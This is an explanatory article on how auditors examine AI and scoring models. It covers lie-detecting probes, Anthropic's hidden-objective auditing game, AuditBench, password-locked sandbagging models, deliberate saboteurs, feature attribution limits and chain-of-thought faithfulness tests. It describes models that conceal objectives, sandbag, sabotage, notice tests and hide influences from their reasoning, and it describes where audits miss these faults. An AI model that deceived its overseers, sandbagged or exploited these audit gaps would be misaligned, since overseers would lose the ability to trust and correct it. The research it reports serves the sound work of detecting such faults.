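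With predictions alone, the probe could not detect misreported answers, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps information about the input that later layers have lost.

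Despite this result, an auditor with black-box access might still catch false reports. The probe judged one answer at a time, whereas a human auditor could collect many answers from one model and look for contradictions. Internal access doesn't guarantee detection either, since a developer who misreports an answer might also misreport activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers are harder to fake than one output, but that the auditor would then need a sophisticated probe and many samples to check for consistency. For classifiers this small, a cryptographic proof of each answer would be a more direct remedy.

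### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues plot their results like a contour map, where each line joins combinations of resources that give an equally good audit. If a line runs from much access and few queries to little access and many queries, the auditor can substitute one for the other, and the slope shows how many extra queries make up for a given loss of access. If adding a resource never moves the auditor to a better line, the auditor has no reason to negotiate for it.

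An auditor looking for fairness gaps loses very little if an operator refuses internal access but offers more queries instead. More data is a much poorer substitute when the auditor is looking for lies. A probe with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. The maps plot the best of 64 runs on the test cases, which inflates the score of every combination, so a difference of 0.02 deserves some caution.

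The rate also depends on the model. Probes that used the reply text alone scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, a model from the French company of the same name. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator who based an access rule on tests of Gemma would give Mistral's auditors too little access.

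Extra queries also create risks for the operator. As Goyal and colleagues note, outsiders have used ordinary query access to extract a model's training data, so a company may object to a generous query allowance for the same reasons it objects to showing activations.

The lie detectors did much worse on lies unlike those in their training examples. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new kinds. The new kinds included denying knowledge of an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose, and contradicting the model's own established description of itself. On another kind, in which a model switched its answer under similar pressure, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. More training transcripts made these results slightly worse on average. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an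 instruction to deceive rather than lying itself. Since an auditor seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, 0.67 is probably the better estimate of how the detectors would perform in a real audit.

There are other reasons the exchange rates may not apply directly to real audits. The classifiers in two of the tasks had only five inputs and three small hidden layers, which makes them simpler than the hypothetical city's fraud model with its 30 fields. The researchers tested access to activations only, not to weights, training data or documentation. They also needed full access and known answers to train the probes, which an auditor in the field would not have. A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, so each result is a lower bound on what is achievable.

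### The search for a hidden objective

The researchers who used the probes already had a question to answer, but auditors of a real system often have to find out what to ask. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied this harder problem with an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the researchers trained a version of Claude on material about 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. One of these was that reward models give higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs in them. The researchers then trained the model to seek high marks at the expense of what users wanted, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta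 and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model on Llama in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their version also exploited five biases that they had kept out of the later training on rewarded answers, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not only a list of habits.

Four teams investigated the original model. The three that had its weights and samples of its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model through an interface, failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that audits of this kind take human teams a few days.

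Some of the successful teams searched the training data. Others used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often label with a topic, and found features that were active when the model pursued its objective. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply also helped, because the training in concealment had covered only its replies. This last technique is unreliable. It revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples from the original model, and a related method, in which the model continues a text about "the assistant", did so in 11.4 percent. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried both on their version of the model, the rates were close to zero. They found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but they did not run a game to test whether auditors would have understood it.

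The game is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, although people often cite it as support. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show which of them mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the successful teams relied heavily on the data. There were also only four teams, so if access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

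### Audits run by AI agents

Human auditors cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. AI agents can start fresh each time, so researchers can repeat an audit with and without a tool and count the successes. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the game by Marks and colleagues in 13 percent of runs. The agent tended to stick to its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Tools for reading activations and for searching the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may not be representative.

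A later experiment tested access to a model's internals without access to its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. An AI auditor without the training data found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of runs with this tool, and in less than 3 percent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. So access to the internals helped little in this game without a suitable tool, at least for an AI auditor that lacked the training data. The tool's descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic recommends confirming them by independent methods.

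The results above all concern a single hidden objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

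With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most effective tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58.0 percent. It used a second language model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the audited model then continued. White-box tools were less effective. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

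One reason is that the agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, which pointed directly to a model that faked solutions to coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Some tools also produced false leads. When the researchers altered activations to make models more honest, the models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

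The benchmark shows that granting deeper access is not enough, but it does not refute the argument by Casper and colleagues for such access, because a better auditor might have used the same white-box tools well. It also shows that black-box access varies in strength. The winning tool needs control over the exact text that enters the model, without the usual division into user and assistant turns. A public chat window does not provide that control, but an operator could provide it without revealing the model's weights.

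Material about how a company uses its model can improve black-box tests too. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well test conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but how often the audited models cheated on tasks did not change significantly. Realism matters because a model may behave differently if it detects a test. In one coding evaluation, Anthropic's activation-reading tool found signs that Claude suspected a test in 16 percent of cases, although Claude never said so. The tool found such signs in less than 1 percent of real conversations. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the background given to an AI auditor can also affect its findings in tests for sycophancy, cheating and compliance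 with harmful instructions.

### Telling faulty models from sound ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would flag a sound model as faulty. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic included both faulty and sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means that a model conceals its true abilities during a test. The researchers gave five models to a team of three or four people. Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password.

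The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three sound ones, partly because the opposing team had given those models odd but harmless habits. The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance, and this method caught the one they had missed. That raised their final score to two out of five, which is still worse than guessing. The same training sometimes improved sound models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

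An easier version of the problem gave a very different result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and added two benign models. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review its reports. The auditor classified all five models correctly, even though some of the saboteurs blatantly sabotaged less than 1 percent of ordinary coding tasks.

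The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its summary left these out, and averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This person was a co-author and did similar work for Anthropic's releases, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an outside expert would do in two hours.

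### What planted faults reveal about natural ones

Researchers plant faults in models so that they know the right answer when they score an auditor. Even though the fault is artificial, an auditor's failure to find it proves that at least one faulty model can pass that kind of audit, so a clean report cannot rule out similar faults in other models.

Success is harder to interpret, because a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues say their sandbagging models may have been unusually hard to catch, because direct training left no written reasoning for an auditor to read. They also say that models that sandbag because of goals they acquired on their own might resist further training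 better than the password-locked models did.

This uncertainty affects how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. If one model in ten has a serious fault and an audit finds 58 percent of faults with no false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. At the 22.2 percent average success rate for the hardest group of models in AuditBench, a clean report lowers it only to about 8 percent. Nobody knows which group natural faults resemble more closely.

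Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that had worked on planted faults also help with natural behaviour. Their agent looked for unexpected replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

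The researchers then gave other AI agents a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these agents could use one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and the tool that turns activations into sentences. None of the three improved the predictions, although all had helped in earlier games with planted faults. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but their output almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

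The tools may still help uncover a concealed objective, which is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that when an auditor has already noticed a behaviour, anyone who can query the model could make the edit and see what happens. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits and repeated sampling, cost them one or two dollars.

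## Experiments on explanations of scoring models

Editing an input shows how one change affects a score. Explanation methods are meant to show more broadly why the model gave a particular person a particular score. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for the score, and a counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have altered the decision. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read without a separate explanation.

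### A score explained in three ways

Suppose a cut-down version of the city's fraud model has only two inputs: whether a household moved recently, and whether rent takes more than half its income. The model returns these scores:

| | Lower rent | High rent |
|---|---|---|
| No recent move | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Recent move | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A household that moved recently and pays a high rent scores 0.40, so the city flags it. SHAP, a popular attribution method, explains the score with Shapley values from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected score. Assume that 20 percent of households moved recently, half pay a high rent, and the two are unrelated.

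1. With neither input known, the expected score is the average over all households, 0.13.
2. With only the move known, it is the average of 0.10 and 0.40, or 0.25.
3. With only the rent known, it is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20.
4. With both known, it is 0.40.

The move adds 0.12 when it comes first (0.25 − 0.13) and 0.20 when it comes second (0.40 − 0.20), so its Shapley value is 0.16. The rent adds 0.07 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second, so its value is 0.11. The two values sum to 0.27, the gap between this household's score and the average score.

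Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for input *j* of a model with *d* inputs:

φⱼ = Σ [|*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*)]

The sum runs over every set *J* of the other inputs, and *v*(*J*) is the expected score when only the inputs in *J* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, but the full fraud model's 30 have more than a billion, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

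SHAP needs only black-box access and a realistic set of households to average over. LIME also needs only query access, which it uses to fit a simple formula to the model's outputs for inputs close to a single case. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad need white-box access because they calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in each input.

A counterfactual explanation for the same household might be "If you had not moved recently, your score would have been 0.15 and we would not have flagged you." A lower rent would also have prevented the flag, with a score of 0.10. Each is a single change, so the way the software measures distance determines which one the household is told about. The software can search for counterfactuals using only queries, although Günther and colleagues point out that practical search methods may miss the closest one.

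*Show Me How* (2025) lists the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues originally gave counterfactuals: to explain a decision, to provide grounds for contesting it, and to show how to get a different one. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, counterfactuals alone are unlikely to be enough to contest a decision. To remedy this, it proposes that caseworkers with legal and statistical training help people choose a series of queries.

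An auditor can check a counterfactual with one query, but people tend to infer more from it than that query can confirm. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant told that their account balance was too low. The applicant will naturally assume that any sufficiently high balance would do, but a complex model might approve one balance and reject a higher one. The paper proposes that each explanation come with a statement of what the recipient can validly infer from it.

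The two-input table is a readable model because anyone can see every decision it could make. Larger readable models include short decision trees, lists of if-then rules and weighted sums. To read one, an auditor needs white-box access or a copy published by the operator, along with documents that define the inputs.

### Do attribution methods agree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

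To measure the problem, the researchers used records of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, had rated as high or low risk. They trained a neural network to predict the rating from seven inputs and explained its predictions with six attribution methods. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs.

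The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. An auditor who relied on intuition would discard the explanations that revealed something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who had seen such disagreements in their own work, 12 either used personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

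More recent work suggests that many of these conflicts are only apparent. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), methods often compute different quantities, so they need not agree. In the two-input model, removing the recent move reduces the household's score by 0.25 and lowering the rent reduces it by 0.30, so rent matters more by this measure. But the move has the higher Shapley value, because recent moves are rarer and knowing about one shifts the expected score further from the average. Both rankings are correct. The paper recommends that before reporting a disagreement, users check that the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and averaging rule, and have little sampling error.

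Even when the settings match, an auditor's ranking of inputs by importance may be right for the audited model and wrong after the supplier retrains it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. If income and rent rise together, for example, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next an equally accurate one that relies mostly on rent.

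### What attribution cannot tell an auditor

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on baseline inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

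The theorem means that an input's attribution does not reveal how the score would change if that input changed. For any attribution value, there is a model in which raising the input raises the score, another in which it lowers the score, and another in which it has no effect. A test based on the attribution alone therefore cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Suppose rent is a model's only input, and a household paying €900 a month scores 0.10, which is also the average score. SHAP attributions must add up to the difference between the household's score and the average, so rent gets an attribution of zero. At €950 the score might still be 0.10, or it might jump to 0.35. As long as the average stays the same, the attribution at €900 is zero in both cases, because SHAP compares the household with all the others, many of them very different. The auditor wants to know how a small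 change in this household's rent would affect its score.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe.

The guarantee fails only for sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, not linear ones. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so attribution might still work on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing, both at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that input. Simpler methods, such as LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data. The researchers recommend repeatedly querying the model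 with changed inputs, which directly shows how the output responds.

Günther and colleagues extend the argument to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction already shows. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals are uninformative if the auditor knows only that the score varies smoothly. Both become informative if the trees are shallow or there is a limit on how steeply the score can change. An auditor who receives only Shapley values should therefore also ask for evidence of the model's complexity, such as the maximum depth of its trees. Operators can also deliberately make explanations misleading, which is hard to detect afterwards.

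### Finding a fault without a warning

These limits might matter less if explanations still helped people find faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting faults in image models. In one set of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image from a child who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to use the tag instead of the bones. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images changed its answer to the category paired with that signal more than 85 percent of the time.

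They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess models that classified dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false signals. Some participants saw heatmaps of important pixels (SmoothGrad), how much human-defined concepts such as stripes affected the output (TCAV), or the most influential training images. Others saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

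| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the group that saw concepts rejected it after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the fault is unknown, which is fair if success means getting people to reject the faulty model. But heatmaps and concepts lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 while the sound model's stayed at 4, and that might be enough to make an auditor look further.

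Heatmaps also produced false alarms in a separate analysis, where they highlighted the hospital tag even for models that did not use it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some methods may reveal unknown faults if researchers compare explanations from faulty and sound models. An outside auditor rarely has a model known to be sound. Explanations seem more useful when people know what kind of fault to look for. In a small study in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), some attribution methods helped participants judge how far a hate-speech classifier relied on racial bias, but the participants already knew from the question that they should consider race.

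Irrelevant detail can make a faulty model more convincing. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7 percent accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8 percent accurate. The researchers showed eight of the model's predictions to 83 lay participants. Some participants also saw accuracy figures, and others saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

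Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent for the others. Nobody fully identified the rule. The experiment shows the risk of letting an operator choose which details an auditor sees. With black-box access, an auditor could have exposed this model by changing a candidate's race and querying it again. The experiment doesn't test SHAP or similar methods, because the researchers deliberately left out measures of each input's importance.

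### Doctors and a biased model

Medical experts might do better than lay participants because they know which parts of an image should matter. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that tested this, published in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians first worked without AI, then with predictions from a reasonably accurate model in some cases and a deliberately biased one in others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas the model had used.

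Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. Adding heatmaps to the biased model therefore improved accuracy by about two points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without AI.

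The heatmaps often made the fault visible, because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. But a clinician had to understand what the colours meant and recognise that the model was using the wrong evidence. The participants were also treating one case at a time, not auditing the model. An auditor could have seen the pattern more easily by comparing heatmaps from many older and younger patients.

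Later studies with clinicians support a cautious view. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with a median of 10 clinicians, and rated about 60 percent of them at high risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies that reported harm, clinicians accepted 86 percent of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

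The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better diagnostic decisions, but this overstates what explanations contribute. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heatmaps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

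A more encouraging study, cited in the 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) may explain why results vary so much. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments suggests that explanations help when they supply information the person lacks. In one experiment, explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations made little difference because they contained little that could improve people's own judgement.

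### Should high-stakes models be readable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes settings, because explanations perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should instead build models that people can read. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises her argument that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be equal to the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user may not know where.

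The argument is strong against a simple formula used in place of the whole model, but weaker against a counterfactual explanation, which can be exactly right about one case without describing any other.

Critics reply that readable models may be less accurate, but *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) rejects this as a general rule and holds that for high-stakes decisions one should always try to build a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one. Krishna and colleagues trained both kinds of model for their attribution tests, which allows a small comparison. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, and a neural network both reached 84 percent accuracy, though they were predicting COMPAS ratings, not actual reoffending. On the credit data, logistic regression reached 74 percent and the neural network 70, but the test had only 200 cases, so the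 difference could easily be chance. These results give no sign that the neural network's complexity made it more accurate.

The trade-off between accuracy and readability is more plausible for scans, where the inputs are thousands of pixels and a short list of rules can't easily describe a tumour. Hatherley (2025, *Data over dialogue*) takes the trade-off seriously in medicine but doubts that current explanation methods can resolve it. A hospital may have to choose between a more accurate model that nobody can read and a readable one that misses more disease. The operator of a welfare score with 30 inputs has much less excuse for an opaque model, and Amsterdam chose a readable one to detect welfare fraud.

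The other reply is that people who can read a model may still not understand it. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes.

Building explanations into a model does not guarantee that experts benefit from them. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a neural network that estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of images from its training data. Users can see those comparisons, but the full calculation is far too long to read. Nine sonographers and one doctor each judged 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and 14.3 days when they also saw the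 comparisons. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some participants did worse with the comparisons than with the estimates alone. The comparisons slightly raised participants' confidence in their own estimates but not their trust in the model, and none of their answers to questions asked beforehand predicted who would benefit.

An auditor who can read a model's whole formula has an easier task than these clinicians, who had to decide case by case when to overrule the model. But even if the formula shows a weight on recent moves, the auditor needs data on who moves to tell whether recent moves are a proxy for foreign origin.

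## Experiments on the reasons language models give

A large language model has billions of weights and can't be read as a short formula, but an auditor can ask it to explain its answers. A hospital that asks such a model which patient should get a bed receives a recommendation and a paragraph defending it. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

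### Why the text and the calculation can differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It runs a fixed sequence of calculations on all the text so far to produce each token, adds the token to the text and repeats. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore affect it, because that reasoning is part of the text the model uses to calculate the answer. But if one round of calculation is enough to determine the answer, the reasoning may only justify a choice that the model's internal state already contained, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls post-hoc reasoning. When a task takes more steps than one round allows, the model has to write down intermediate results, as a person does in long division.

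One way to tell these cases apart is to change the model's written reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and checks whether the rest of the text follows them. The results can be hard to interpret, because when a model ignores an inserted mistake and answers correctly, its answer is better but the written reasoning is a less faithful account of how it got there.

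An auditor's findings also depend on which text the operator provides. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and examined 10,506 answers that misleading cues had changed. In 55.4 percent of cases, the model acknowledged the cue in its preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer. In 11.8 percent, it acknowledged the cue in neither. An auditor who saw only the final answers would therefore have found no acknowledgment of the cue in about two-thirds of cases.

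### The cue test

The standard test of faithfulness goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a current version of the test:

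1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a wrong option. One cue states that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, count the cue as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning behind each influenced answer acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a cue in which the model's reasoning acknowledges that cue. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of cue and measured rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. They also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting cues, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

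Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had measured. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

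Young also judged the same answers by two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other accepted any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Judged faithful by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged faithful by phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
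| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor cue probably arises because reasoning can mention the professor without identifying the professor's opinion as what determined the answer. An auditor who quotes a faithfulness rate therefore has to specify the model, the cue and the standard used to judge faithfulness.

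*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find an argument for it, and that argument might then determine the answer. The written argument would be genuine but incomplete, and an auditor checking it for improper influences would not find the professor's opinion there.

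### Results for current models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model, they selected 60 graduate-level science questions that it could already answer, so that it would have less reason to rely on a cue. The cue was a wrong answer placed in data attached to the question. They counted how often the model gave that answer without acknowledging the cue, then subtracted how often it gave the same answer when there was no cue.

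The result was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure may be less reliable because developers of closed models often release only a generated summary of the reasoning. If the researchers had only a summary, it may have left out some acknowledgements.

The researchers then made the cue harder to use. The attached data now gave a rule for calculating the wrong answer instead of stating it. One such rule was (X + D) mod 4, with letters standing for numbers from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C. Unacknowledged use of the cue fell close to zero for most models, and from 38 points to 5 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder cues often, but almost always disclosed it.

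Dhoot and colleagues see this as support for monitoring a model's reasoning when harmful behaviour would require substantial calculation. They acknowledge that the models may have been unable to work out the cue without writing out the steps, or may have been less likely to follow it once they had written them out. Many improper influences on an ethical decision are more like the simple cue because they require no calculation. For example, a model can favour a patient because the notes mention a senior doctor's preference.

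Faithfulness can also change during training. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3, whose developers publish the model's intermediate training stages. After training on example answers, the model's stated reasons omitted the cue in 43 percent of the answers that followed it. That share rose to 57 percent after further training on preferred answers. An auditor would therefore need to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

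Hospital assistants and similar systems often retrieve emails or notes, so a cue about the user's views may come from those documents instead of the user's question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in 15 open-weight models. The cues revealed a user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative politics, or a utilitarian or duty-based view of ethics. The researchers counted a model's reasoning as disclosing the cue's influence only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer.

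All 15 models disclosed less when a tool supplied the text than when the user supplied the same text. They also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Answers that followed the preference without saying so were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four.

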